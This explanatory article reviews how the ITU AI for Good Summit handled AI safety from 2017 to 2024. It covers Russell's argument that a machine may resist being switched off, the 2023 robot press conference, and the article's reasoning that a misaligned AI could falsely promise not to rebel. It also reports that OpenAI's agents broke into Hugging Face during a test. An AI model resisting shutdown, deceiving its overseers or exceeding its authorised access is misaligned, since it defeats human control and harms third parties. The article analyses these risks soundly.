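# How the ITU AI for Good Summit has treated AI safety and catastrophic risk

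## The summit's purpose and the place of risk in its programmes, 2017 to 2022

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has run the AI for Good Global Summit, a meeting about artificial intelligence based in Geneva, since 2017. ITU, founded in 1865, is the United Nations agency for information and communication technology. It is best known as the body through which governments and companies agree the standards behind mobile networks and video compression. The summit aims to find and promote uses of AI that help the UN's development work, but speakers have also warned there about the dangers of AI since the first morning of the first meeting.

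### Why ITU started the summit

ITU organised the first summit, on 7 to 9 June 2017, with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that awards prizes for solving large technical and social problems. Twenty UN agencies joined as partners. ITU explained on its event page that AI would soon influence large parts of people's lives, so governments, industry, academia and civil society ought to consider together what it offered. Houlin Zhao, ITU's Secretary-General at the time, gave a more immediate reason in his welcome speech. António Guterres, the new head of the UN, had telephoned him in February to ask for briefings on AI, and was delaying a planned AI advisory committee until after the summit. Zhao's account comes from the captions of the opening day, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), which the captioning firm marked as a rough draft. A news report of the same day, Intellectual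 Property Watch's *Summit*, also mentions the committee.

Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE, the venture investor Stephen Ibaraki, and Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of ITU's standardisation bureau, steered the first meeting. Zhao led ITU until the end of 2022. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who chaired the closing session in 2017 as ITU's chief of strategy, then succeeded him.

The summit's programme depends largely on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals on poverty, health, education, climate and other matters that UN members set for 2030. The organisers wanted AI projects that would advance them. The programme for the second meeting, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2018), refers participants to the 169 targets and 230 or so indicators by which the UN measures progress. Sessions on crop yields or teaching fit this scheme easily, but a session on keeping control of a machine more capable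 than its makers does not, because no goal covers that subject. The nearest is Goal 16, on peace and justice, which could include sessions on weapons.

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through error, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to get a system to pursue what people intend, including in situations they did not foresee. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society. An existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most worries about existential risk involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people.

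### What the speakers said in 2017

The fullest record of the three days is ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), which is 87 pages long. Pages 20 to 30 describe 23 examples of AI at work, including cholera forecasts, satellite pictures of Kenyan fields and a robot that guides visitors and serves coffee. Pages 31 and 32 cover "potential perils". The section on examples has only about twice as many words as the one on perils, since the layout gives many examples half a page each. Some of the text on perils has little to do with them, such as a plea by Robert Opp of the World Food Programme to design AI around the needs of the most vulnerable, which is a point about development. The report's gravest remark is in the chapter on ethics, where the computer scientist Joseph Konstan argued for holding machines to a higher standard than people in war because autonomous weapons could annihilate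 humanity within minutes.

The argument about alignment came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, who spoke in the last plenary of the first day. His case rests on the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved because his food did too. The better a machine is, the more completely it achieves the purpose people give it, exactly as they stated it. But people have a long history of stating purposes badly, usually by leaving out things they care about and never thought to mention. Making machines more capable turns such mistakes from nuisances into disasters unless people also get better at specifying what they want. This can happen even if the machine is neither hostile nor conscious. Russell's remedy, as ITU recorded it, was "human-compatible AI".

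Russell called the idea that someone could switch the machine off "ridiculous", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press report of the session by De Geyter (2017). The report does not give Russell's reasons, but slides from his other talks do. One set, which the Future of Life Institute (2017) put online, includes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire. Another set, on the website of MIRI, an alignment research institute in Berkeley, explains that interference might fail because a machine is more likely to achieve its main goal, whatever that is, if it stays in existence and acquires more resources. Russell often illustrates this with a machine told to fetch the coffee. It cannot do that once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from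 switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

He also talked about people using AI to do harm on purpose, which he thought could become a much worse problem than malware. He considered malware already serious, putting direct theft from bank accounts at more than 100 billion dollars a year.

Izumi Nakamitsu, who had become the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs five weeks earlier, gave the summit its most detailed account of a present danger. She told the first plenary that armed forces already had weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves, mostly used in limited settings far from civilians, such as air defence at sea. She said no technical barrier prevented their use elsewhere, so a machine could kill someone without direct human involvement. She expected the distance between the user of force and its victim to make force easier to use.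 She also worried about malicious people obtaining the weapons and about battles becoming unpredictably fast and complex. No multilateral standards covered military AI. A group of government experts was due to discuss autonomous weapons that November under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms causing needless or indiscriminate suffering.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale who moderated the session, then connected the issue to AI safety in general. According to ITU's captions, he pointed out that lethal autonomy is a feature that engineers could add to almost any weapon, including nuclear weapons. Researchers who had signed a petition for a ban feared that without a ban, efforts to keep AI safe and under control would fail entirely. Wallach doubted that governments had the will to act. Nakamitsu replied that her job required her to be an optimist,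 and that the companies and scientists in the room could persuade their governments to act.

The last speaker of that plenary was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a founder of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Bengio later became a prominent voice on catastrophic risk, but in 2017 he told the audience that the field was "very, very far" from human-level AI. He said that nearly every impressive application depended on supervised learning, in which people give the computer the right answers for millions of cases, and that the resulting systems made crazy mistakes. He showed two pictures that differed only by tiny changes to the pixels, which a computer had labelled as a dog and an ostrich. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directed a Swiss AI laboratory, had a different view of where AI was heading. He had said that morning that robots would in the long run transcend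 humans, and he sounded untroubled by it.

If Bengio was right that advanced AI was far off, a development summit could reasonably leave the problem of controlling it for later. But Russell's slides include an example of how badly experts can misjudge what is far off. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This does not show that experts were wrong about AI in 2017, but it is a fair argument for starting early on a problem that may take decades to solve.

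### The breakthrough groups

The organisers wanted proposals as well as speeches, and for these they set up 16 "breakthrough groups", parallel working sessions on the second and third days. The themes were:

| Heading | Groups |
|--|--|
| Privacy, ethics and societal challenges | Privacy and security; future of work; ethical development of AI; humans and machines |
| Common good and sustainable living | Prosperity; health; data for social good; smart cities |
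| Capacity building and poverty reduction | Hunger; education; disaster relief; equality in access to AI |
| Investment and designing the future | Approaches by government and industry; impact investment; measures of success; roadmap for collaboration |

None of the groups had the control of advanced AI as its subject. According to the 2017 programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), their task was to bring back "near-term, practical applications of AI". The groups on privacy and ethics were given the same wording as those on hunger and health, so a group could propose limits on AI only by interpreting its instructions rather loosely.

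The ethics group came closest. Its rapporteur, Andy Chen of the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, summed up a plan for controlling AI: monitor what a system does, determine how risky the activity is, and decide what the "kill switch" would be, which would establish a threshold of acceptable risk. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar from Delhi, asked for globally agreed ways of assessing and reducing the risks. These are recognisable safety measures, but the plan assumes that the kill switch will work, which Russell had disputed the previous afternoon. ITU's summary gives no sign that the group discussed his objection. On the way forward, the summary stresses ethical guidelines that put the effects of AI on developing countries first, and it does not mention the kill switch again.

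### Evanoff's criticism

As the first summit opened, Kyle Evanoff welcomed it in *The Inaugural AI for Good Global Summit Is a Milestone*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but he had two complaints. He thought the agenda dwelt on the problems that AI could solve and paid too little attention to the dangers of AI itself. He also thought the partnership with XPRIZE gave private organisers too much power to set that agenda, and he called XPRIZE's founder, Peter Diamandis, an "outspoken techno-optimist". He considered the second complaint more serious because Silicon Valley might gain influence over the governance of AI with each summit.

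The risks he had in mind were automated propaganda in elections, autonomous weapons, and AGI. He explained the existential worry that a system with general intelligence might improve itself repeatedly until it surpassed every human, and could then be impossible to control, whatever its makers had intended. He noted that many experts thought AGI possible by 2050, a timetable similar to that of climate change. He wanted the UN to use its limited resources to reduce such risks and to leave promoting innovation to governments and companies. As first steps, he suggested bringing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and formally adopting safety principles like those from the Beneficial AI conference of January 2017.

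Evanoff based his first complaint on the draft programme, and it proved too pessimistic about the talks. Nakamitsu and Russell seriously discussed two of his three risks on the first day, and Salil Shetty of Amnesty International raised the third when he warned about AI's part in recent elections, as Swissinfo's *How can artificial intelligence be leveraged for the greater good?* (2017) reported. ITU had promised some of this in its press release for the opening, *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017), which has a sentence on safe and ethical development and protection against unintended consequences.

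In the closing session, Russell said that he had spent much of his talk on risks because he was sure everyone else would talk about opportunities, and that he had been right, according to ITU's rough captions, *Applying AI for Good* (2017). He was exaggerating, given Nakamitsu's speech, and he did not mean it as a complaint. He called the wealth of opportunities a very positive part of the meeting and praised ITU for a near miracle in bringing so many agencies and researchers together. Still, his remark suggests that the argument about alignment reached the summit because one invited speaker chose to make it. Evanoff's complaint also remains valid for the breakthrough groups, where the summit did its planning.

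The list of committees gives some support to his second complaint. Banifatemi of XPRIZE chaired the programme committee, and two of the three people on the steering committee came from outside the UN. XPRIZE also led the group on measures of success and co-led the roadmap group with ITU. But eight UN bodies sat on the programme committee too, and Zhao was hardly more cautious than Diamandis. In his welcome speech, Zhao looked forward to working with industry "to promote AI innovation", while Diamandis at least asked for guidelines in his video. The focus on the SDGs would probably have kept AGI off the list of working groups even without Silicon Valley's influence.

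### The second summit and after

In 2018 safety got its own panel. The second summit ran from 15 to 17 May, and its aim was to launch projects within months. ITU wrote afterwards that the summit "was not about reporting, it was about building." On the first afternoon participants chose between five parallel panels, one of them titled "Safe and Secure AI". The others covered applications in the field, education, data and social inclusion.

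Thomas Wiegand, an engineer who runs a research institute in Berlin, moderated the panel and opened with three meanings of safety, recorded in the raw captions of ITU's *Safe and Secure AI* (2018). He said a system should work as its engineers intended, its existence should reflect a consensus among the people it affects, and it should withstand attack. To illustrate the third, he asked the audience to imagine hackers taking over a million self-driving cars. This idea of safety is broader than Russell's but in one respect shallower, because a machine can work exactly as its engineers intended and still pursue a purpose they chose badly.

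The first speaker, Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation office, presented five projects, mostly related to refugees. He argued that people worry too much about the misuse of data and too little about its "missed use", the help that never arrives because nobody analysed the data. Rob McCargow of the accountancy firm PwC followed with a PwC survey in which 72% of chief executives expected AI to be the business advantage of the future and 67% expected it to damage trust in business. He conceded that companies lacked the necessary guardrails. PwC also sponsored the summit in both years, which slightly supports Evanoff. Wojciech Samek, a colleague of Wiegand's, was scheduled to speak on making neural networks transparent. This is a branch of what researchers now call interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model so that people can explain and check its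 behaviour.

The second day was devoted to four tracks on satellites, health, smart cities and "Trust in AI", described in the programme as the heart of the summit. The leaders of the trust track knew the literature on catastrophic risk well. One of them, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, had helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk. But trust is a broader subject than safety and easier to turn into a project for the SDGs, and the talks they scheduled were about more immediate concerns, such as a poultry app for East African farmers, trust in mental healthcare and the meaning of fairness in different cultures.

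Russell, the summit's best-known advocate of alignment, returned in 2018 to lead the track on satellites. He was qualified for it, having worked with the UN's nuclear test ban organisation on telling explosions from earthquakes, and the track also covered poverty, deforestation and farming. He continued his warnings outside the track, in a video interview at the summit, ITU's *How the responsible use of AI will determine its impact*. He argued that anyone building something more intelligent and powerful than humans needs to know how to control it. He granted that AI had a long way to go before it posed a real threat, but he refused to set risks against benefits: "you can't have the benefits unless you address the risks."

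ITU held a third summit in Geneva in May 2019. Because of the pandemic, the summit ran online from 2020 to 2022 as a year-round series of sessions, and it returned to Geneva in July 2023. The 2017 and 2018 programmes do not indicate how much time those later sessions spent on safety.

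## The 2023 press conference with humanoid robots

When the summit returned to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2023, ChatGPT had been public for seven months and the dangers of AI had become front-page news. In March, technologists and researchers had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) recounted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google in May and warned against expanding AI further until scientists knew whether they could control it. ITU's most widely reported contribution that summer was a press conference where journalists questioned humanoid robots.

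In April, ITU (2023) advertised the event as the first press conference with humanoid social robots, machines with human-like faces or bodies built to converse with people. On 7 July, nine of them sat or stood at a podium beside some of their makers. The moderator, Chris Cartwright, said the purpose was to show "the capabilities, and perhaps the limitations" of robotics and how it could support the SDGs, according to the shot list for the video *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (United Nations, 2023). The makers introduced their robots, then reporters asked questions. Organisers had told the reporters to speak slowly and clearly, and to attribute any delays to the internet connection, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023).

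### The exchanges on danger

The transcript in Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit* is the fullest text of the robots' answers. The UN's shot list confirms some of the quotations but not the one about rebellion, which several news reports carried in the same words.

An early question was whether robots could lead governments better than people, given the "numerous disastrous decisions" of human leaders. Sophia, a Hanson Robotics robot, answered that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently and effectively, without the biases and emotions that cloud human decisions. Wright (2023), in *‘Mind-blowing’ AI for good… or AI gone bad*, pointed out that the question's wording may have influenced this answer. David Hanson, Sophia's maker, objected that all of the robot's data came from people, so it would still contain human biases. He then asked whether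 humans and AI might make the best decisions together. Sophia replied that the two could create "an effective synergy".

A news agency report in Gulf Times described this as Sophia revising its statement after its creator disagreed, which is only half right. The second answer did drop the claim that robots would lead better, but Hanson had supplied the replacement in his own question. On the point he had argued, nothing changed. In Slashdot's transcript the second answer still credits AI with "unbiased data", as does the version in The National. (The UN's shot list garbles the phrase.)

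A reporter from Qatar asked whether the robots would destroy human beings, and in particular millions of jobs. Nadine, a robot from the University of Geneva, began by saying that it does not sing, apparently because the software had misheard the question, and then said that AI would create some jobs and replace others. Grace, a medical robot in a nurse's uniform, then gave the less sensible answer that it would work alongside people and would not replace any existing jobs. Ben Goertzel, whose company SingularityNET makes Grace, asked, "Are you sure about that Grace?" and the robot said it was.

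Agence France-Presse asked about global regulation. Desdemona, a robot that sings in a rock band, replied that it did not believe in limitations, "only opportunities". Ai-Da, a robot that paints portraits, favoured regulating some forms of AI and called for urgent discussion. News reports linked Ai-Da's answer to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had called for regulation at the summit. Global News' *Robots say they won't rebel against humans* (2023) wrongly called him Ai-Da's creator; ITU's list names Aidan Meller. In Slashdot's transcript, the expert Ai-Da cited was Hinton.

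In the last and best-known exchange, the reporter from Qatar tried three times to ask Ameca, a robot from the British company Engineered Arts, whether it intended to rebel. Ameca interrupted each time, once with "How can I help you?" On the fourth attempt, the reporter asked about a rebellion against the robot's boss and creator, Will Jackson, who was sitting beside it. Ameca replied, "I'm not sure why you would think that," and added that its creator had been nothing but kind and that it was very happy with its current situation.

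### Where the words came from

When someone asks a talking robot of this kind a question, a microphone picks up the sound and software turns it into text. A second program then supplies a text answer. This program may be a language model, which builds a reply word by word from patterns learned from a vast amount of human writing, or it may select a line that somebody wrote in advance. A synthetic voice reads the answer aloud while motors move the robot's lips, eyes and eyebrows.

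Jackson explained how Ameca answered to Taylor (2023), in *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*. The text came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which took about two seconds to produce a sensible answer. Engineered Arts had programmed the robot to look up and to the left while it waited, so that people would not think it had frozen. Many viewers thought it was rolling its eyes in exasperation at the question about rebellion. Jackson thought they misread the movement because the robot was low on the table, so its eyes stayed on the reporter as they turned upwards.

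Sophia uses both generated and scripted text. The New Yorker's *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human* (2026) reports that Sophia sends each question to a server running several language models, partly built from ChatGPT, and calls the robot "an embodied chatbot". Sophia may have worked differently at the 2023 press conference. Hanson Robotics also employs writers, including the theatre director Thomas Riccio, who has been its lead character writer since 2005.

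The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built the android Geminoid in his own likeness. Photo captions in Gulf Times call it "tele-operated", meaning a person controls it from a distance, so it needed neither kind of text. Cartwright had introduced all nine robots as "AI enabled".

ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* later described the journalists' session with the robots as "spontaneous, unscripted questions and answers". The Associated Press reported that organisers did not specify how far people had scripted or programmed the answers, and that some of the robots could give preprogrammed responses. The transcript supports ITU in part. When a Reuters reporter asked Ameca whether it would soon "hit the mainstream", the reply included a promise not to hit anyone, which a writer is unlikely to have prepared. Desdemona's answers look less spontaneous. They keep returning to making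 the world or the universe a playground, whatever the question, which suggests either stock lines or detailed written instructions about the character. An answer that nobody wrote in advance can still closely follow such instructions. ITU could have settled the matter by publishing how each robot's answers were produced.

### Why the promise not to rebel proves nothing

Ameca's answer about rebellion is evidence that the machine is safe only if a safe machine would be more likely to give that answer than an unsafe one. If Jackson is right that language models have no intentions, good or bad, the answer does not describe any intention. GPT-3 received a question about a robot and its creator and produced a fitting reply. The process Jackson described does not include checking how he treats the robot or how satisfied it is, so the words "kind" and "happy" are not based on either.

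A future machine whose aims conflicted with ours would also have good reason to give the same reassuring answer, since admitting the conflict would get it switched off. Because a harmless machine and a dangerous one would both be likely to give that answer, it should not change a listener's opinion of whether the machine is dangerous. Ameca came close to saying this when an Al Jazeera reporter asked how people could know that it would not lie. It replied that nobody could ever know that for sure, then promised to be honest.

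The same reasoning applies to sinister answers. A month earlier, someone had asked Ameca to imagine a nightmare scenario, and it had described robots that control or manipulate people without their knowledge. Taylor reported both answers. The July answer was friendlier because the question was different, not because the robot had changed.

Stuart Russell's argument at the first summit makes the promise even less relevant. He worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly stated purpose, and such a machine could truthfully deny any intention to rebel. A press conference can't show whether it is safe, because people would have to study what it does in many situations or how it works inside.

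### The case for the event and the case against it

The press conference reached a wider public than any panel at the summit could have. News organisations from Canada to the Gulf covered it, and about half of the questions in the transcript concerned trust, danger, jobs or regulation. The National considered it a significant step in enabling public discussion about the future of AI. The event also partly fulfilled Cartwright's promise to show the robots' limitations, which would have taught something to anyone who knew robots only from films. Sophia stopped in the middle of a sentence about poverty and stood blinking, and Ameca broke off and slowly lowered its arm.

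Rich Stanton, writing in PC Gamer's *Bizarroland UN press stunt sees AI robots lined up*, was less kind. He complained that it was unclear how much was scripted, suspected "smoke-and-mirrors" in the explanation for the delays, and dismissed Grace's promise about jobs in cruder terms. He thought the ominous remarks were to be expected from language models, which reflect the anxieties of our science fiction. But even he was partly taken in. He found Desdemona's call for a revolution the most chilling answer and presented it as a response to a question about regulation. In the transcript, it follows a question from the robot's own maker, who asked when it would "spread your message of beneficial AGI" to everyone on the planet.

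The more serious objection is that the format linked AI risk to machines that look like people. Giving GPT-3 a face did not make it more dangerous, and the harms that worried experts in 2023, from mass disinformation to a loss of control over very capable systems, can occur without a robot body. A face also encourages people to treat text as testimony. DW's headline described the robots as reassuring humans, and Global News opened its story by contrasting the robots' efforts to "allay concerns" with the fears of AI's creators that it could wipe out humanity. The UN had encouraged people to talk about the robots this way. Its development programme had made Sophia an "innovation ambassador", and the summit billed several of the humanoids as speakers, as UN News' *UN chief says regulation needed for AI to ‘benefit everyone’* (2023) noted. Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed human-like design at the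 2024 summit.

Jackson, who sells the robot, made the point most clearly. In an email three days after the event, he told Taylor that because the robot seems to listen, think and speak, people easily but wrongly imagine that it works like a human. The case against the press conference would be much weaker if someone had explained this from the podium before the first question.

### What the human speakers said

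ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, had opened the summit the day before, and she spoke about danger in far stronger terms than her predecessor had in 2017. In her keynote, *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Ceremony* (Bogdan-Martin, 2023), she said that the possibility of AI becoming smarter than people had come much closer than anyone expected, even the people who built it. She asked whether developers should pause giant AI experiments, whether we would control AI more than it controls us, and whether it would "help humanity, or destroy it".

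Bogdan-Martin did not answer these questions directly. Her first certainty was that AI development "will not wait", which leaves little room for a pause. Earlier in the speech she had described three possible futures for 2030, the deadline for the SDGs. In the first, AI helps cure diseases, raise crop yields and cut poverty. In the second, governments fail to agree on rules, and AI puts millions of jobs at risk, spreads disinformation and causes social unrest and geopolitical instability. In the third, the breakthroughs arrive but rich countries keep the benefits. None of the three includes the destruction she later asked about or a loss of control over AI systems. Her article before the summit, *For the responsible and inclusive development of AI now*, had the same emphasis. The four governance issues she chose were inclusion, social inequalities, transparency and data.

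She did ask participants for concrete proposals on regulation and "guardrails", a term used often that week. In a message, António Guterres also called for guardrails based on human rights, transparency and accountability.

Harari spoke in a session on that theme, interviewed by Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*. Fortune (2023) reported that he concentrated on bots that pass as people and avoided general warnings about extinction. Harari argued that fake people would undermine trust in public conversation, just as counterfeit money threatens the financial system by undermining trust in the currency. He said democracies could not survive this, although dictatorships might. He did not object to an AI doctor as long as everyone knows it is an AI. *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he proposed 20 years in prison for those who fake people, or who let fake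 people onto their platforms without effective countermeasures.

He also wanted governments to slow the deployment of AI rather than its development, which he thought would be very hard to stop because of an arms-race mentality. The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023) reports that he compared a powerful system to a dangerous virus, which leaves a margin of safety as long as it stays in the laboratory. But viruses have escaped from laboratories, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous ones work under strict containment rules, so the comparison also supports regulating development.

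Russell, back in Geneva, had signed the open letter in March that asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2018 he had granted that AI was a long way from posing a real threat. Now, in SWI swissinfo.ch's *‘In 2023 governments woke up to the realities of AI’*, he said that almost everybody had moved up their estimate of when general-purpose AI would arrive, and that governments needed a framework to ensure that AI systems are safe. He was hopeful that policymakers had belatedly stopped ignoring AGI. He also expected AI to keep replacing routine mental and physical work, and thought societies should prepare for a basic income.

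Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, described two possible futures. *Good bot, bad bot Visions that offer two futures for humanity* (Devlin, 2023) reports that the worse one included out-of-control cybercrime, devastating conflict and a descent into anarchy. Marcus declined to predict which would come. Wright reported that Marcus considered deliberate misinformation, aimed at democracies and markets, the biggest near-term risk. TechRepublic reported that a panel on generative AI also discussed misinformation, along with unequal access to data.

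Some participants had answered the call for proposals. *AI for Good Global Summit Closing Remarks* (Bogdan-Martin, 2023) lists calls for new bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory; the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; and the UN's climate science panel. Other participants had discussed a registry of new or anticipated AI applications and a global observatory. An agency with inspectors could address catastrophic risk directly by checking what developers were building. Bogdan-Martin promised to analyse what was feasible and work towards a roadmap. She made firmer commitments to ITU's usual work: technical standards, policy advice, help for countries with little AI capacity, and a health initiative with two other UN agencies. The British government addressed the most serious risks that November at its own summit at Bletchley Park.

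## The interviews with Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun

Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, returned to the summit on 30 May 2024 to interview Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Altman spoke by video link to a full hall in Geneva. Earlier that month, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people, and OpenAI broke up the team after they left. Leike wrote publicly that the company was not prioritizing safety. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had also just argued in *The Economist* that nobody should trust AI companies to govern themselves. Both had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, days before he got his job back.

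The fullest record of the interview is dig.watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), an automatic transcript of the recording. It contains obvious transcription errors, so some quotations may be slightly inaccurate.

### Altman on safety

Thompson began by asking Altman what big benefit and what big harm would come from AI first. Altman named productivity, especially for programmers, as the benefit. He named cybersecurity as the harm, which he thought "could be quite a problem". Thompson promised to come back to the underlying questions but never asked what kind of attack Altman expected or what OpenAI would do about it.

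It was a good choice. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Most warnings about AI and cybersecurity in 2024 had concerned criminals using the tools. A month after the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework. By November the company had given that rating to two newer models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

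Altman had once said he would worry less about AI if people could understand what happens inside a model, down to a single neuron. When asked whether OpenAI had solved this, he replied, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024) also covered this answer. Thompson asked whether this lack of understanding was an argument against releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, but people know he can follow rules and they can ask him to explain his thinking. He said the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

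The comparison with the brain is right in that a complete account of every neuron might not help anyone. Geoffrey Hinton explained why the next day, in dig.watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). If a network answers yes because 600,000 weak patterns in its data point that way and 300,000 equally weak ones point the other way, there is no short explanation of its answer. Altman made a related point in Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard*, saying that people can understand these systems in important ways, but that fully understanding how they produce their answers may not be feasible.

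But people can predict each other fairly well because they are the same kind of creature and have long experience of how humans behave, including when nobody is watching. A few minutes later, Altman himself called AI an "alien intelligence" and said it was a mistake to assume that it thinks like a human. If he was right, the comparison with Thompson's brain offers little reassurance. Thompson had also asked about new models, and GPT-4's good behaviour is only indirect evidence about a successor that Altman expected to be "hugely better in some areas", though he could not say which.

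That morning, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who campaigns against the harms of technology, had proposed from the same stage that companies spend a million dollars on safety for every million they spend on making their language models more powerful. An article on ITU's AI for Good site reports his claim that 30 times as many people publish papers on AI capabilities as on AI safety. By 2026 he was quoting a spending gap of 2,000 to 1 and crediting the figure to Stuart Russell, according to Shortform's podcast summary *AI Expert Warns*. If either ratio is roughly right, matching the spending would greatly change how AI companies work.

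Altman said of the proposal, "I don't know what that means." He argued that much of the work on GPT-4 was hard to classify, because users want a model to do the task and avoid harmful side effects. He compared the model to an aeroplane, which should get its passengers where they want to go without crashing. Engineers can label some of the design work as safety and some as capability, but on the whole they are building one system. He admitted that aeroplanes were a bad example at the time, after a panel had blown out of a Boeing 737 in flight that January.

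He was right that some of the work serves both purposes. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and less likely to do damage, so the cost can't be divided exactly, but a rough division is possible. Interpretability research and tests for dangerous abilities are ordinarily considered safety work, and in 2023 OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety. To do this, it would have needed some way to distinguish safety work from its other work.

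Altman also did not address who checks the aeroplane's design. Passengers rely on regulators, who inspect an aircraft before it carries anyone and who grounded similar Boeings the day after the panel came off. GPT-4 had no such regulator. OpenAI has since come closer to the critics' view. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it called for structured safety documents before a certain kind of frontier training run continues, and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be a challenge.

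Returning to the aeroplane comparison, Thompson said that everyone in the room was on Altman's plane and asked him to convince them that the wing would not fall off now that Sutskever and Leike had left. Altman replied that when GPT-3 came out, people had doubted that anyone could make such systems safe, and that a few years later OpenAI had done it to a standard he was proud of. He also thought that moving the Superalignment staff closer to other research teams would help. He did not respond to Leike's complaint about priorities. His evidence concerned models already on sale, while the Superalignment team had been preparing for systems that nobody had built yet.

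### Human-like machines and rules for AGI

The year after the robots' press conference, Thompson asked why OpenAI kept making its products seem more like people when so many of the dangers came from impersonation. Altman distinguished "human-compatible" AI from human-like AI. He wanted AI that communicates in ordinary language, and even thought the world should prefer humanoid robots to robots of other shapes, but he did not want people to imagine a human mind behind the words. He cited the name ChatGPT as an example of avoiding that impression, because it sounds like a robot. In 2017, Russell had used "human-compatible" to mean a machine whose aims fit ours, which is much harder to achieve.

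Thompson suggested forbidding ChatGPT from saying "I". Altman said that OpenAI had tried versions of this and that they mostly frustrated users. He was more open to a beep that would identify an artificial voice. The actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that one of OpenAI's voices resembled hers. Altman said only that the voice was not hers and was not supposed to be.

Altman named no regulations when asked which ones might prepare society for a future full of AI. He thought rules written for AGI would be premature, because society and the technology change each other in ways that nobody can work out in advance. He preferred "iterative deployment", or releasing systems, watching what happens and adjusting. This is a sensible way to learn about harms that build up slowly and can be undone, such as students cheating on essays, but it is poorly suited to catastrophes, which may leave no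 chance to adjust.

### Altman on who should decide

Eight years earlier, Altman had told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Without such a board, he said, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. When Thompson read him the quotation, Altman said he still thought "something like that" would be good and that the company continued to discuss it. Thompson asked him to say a little more, but Altman declined, saying, "I will pass. I'm sorry."

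Toner had said on a podcast that week that the board's oversight had not worked at all, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman said that he disagreed "respectfully, but very significantly" with her recollection. He said that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that the company had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. This does not contradict Toner's claim about Twitter, because the directors could have discussed a plan without being told the release date. Altman did not answer the larger argument that a company under commercial pressure should not supervise itself.

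Near the end, Thompson raised an idea Altman had once mentioned on a podcast, in which everyone on Earth tells an AI what they want and the AI helps to make better collective decisions. He asked whether the UN should do that. Altman narrowed the question from governing the world to governing AI. He thought it would be a great project for the UN to discuss how to collect "the alignment set of humanity", meaning people's views on how AI should behave by default and how far each user may change it. He cited OpenAI's Model Spec, a document of rules for its models, as a first step. The rules are fairly detailed. For example, a model might decline a questionable request but should still translate the same request into French.

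A survey of this kind would make the rules more legitimate, but it would not ensure that a model follows them. The answers would also be incomplete, because people leave out things they care about when they say what they want, as in Russell's story of King Midas. A survey falls well short of an elected board, because a company can consult the whole world and still make every decision itself.

Altman spoke in the week that OpenAI set up a safety and security committee of its board. In his closing advice, he told the regulators in the hall that they had a moral duty to bring AI's benefits to the world as well as serious risks to reduce. He asked them not to let either the short term or the long term distract them from the other and, above all, "don't neglect the long term" (the end of his sentence is garbled). The advice was good, but it fitted badly with his earlier remark that rules for AGI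 would be premature.

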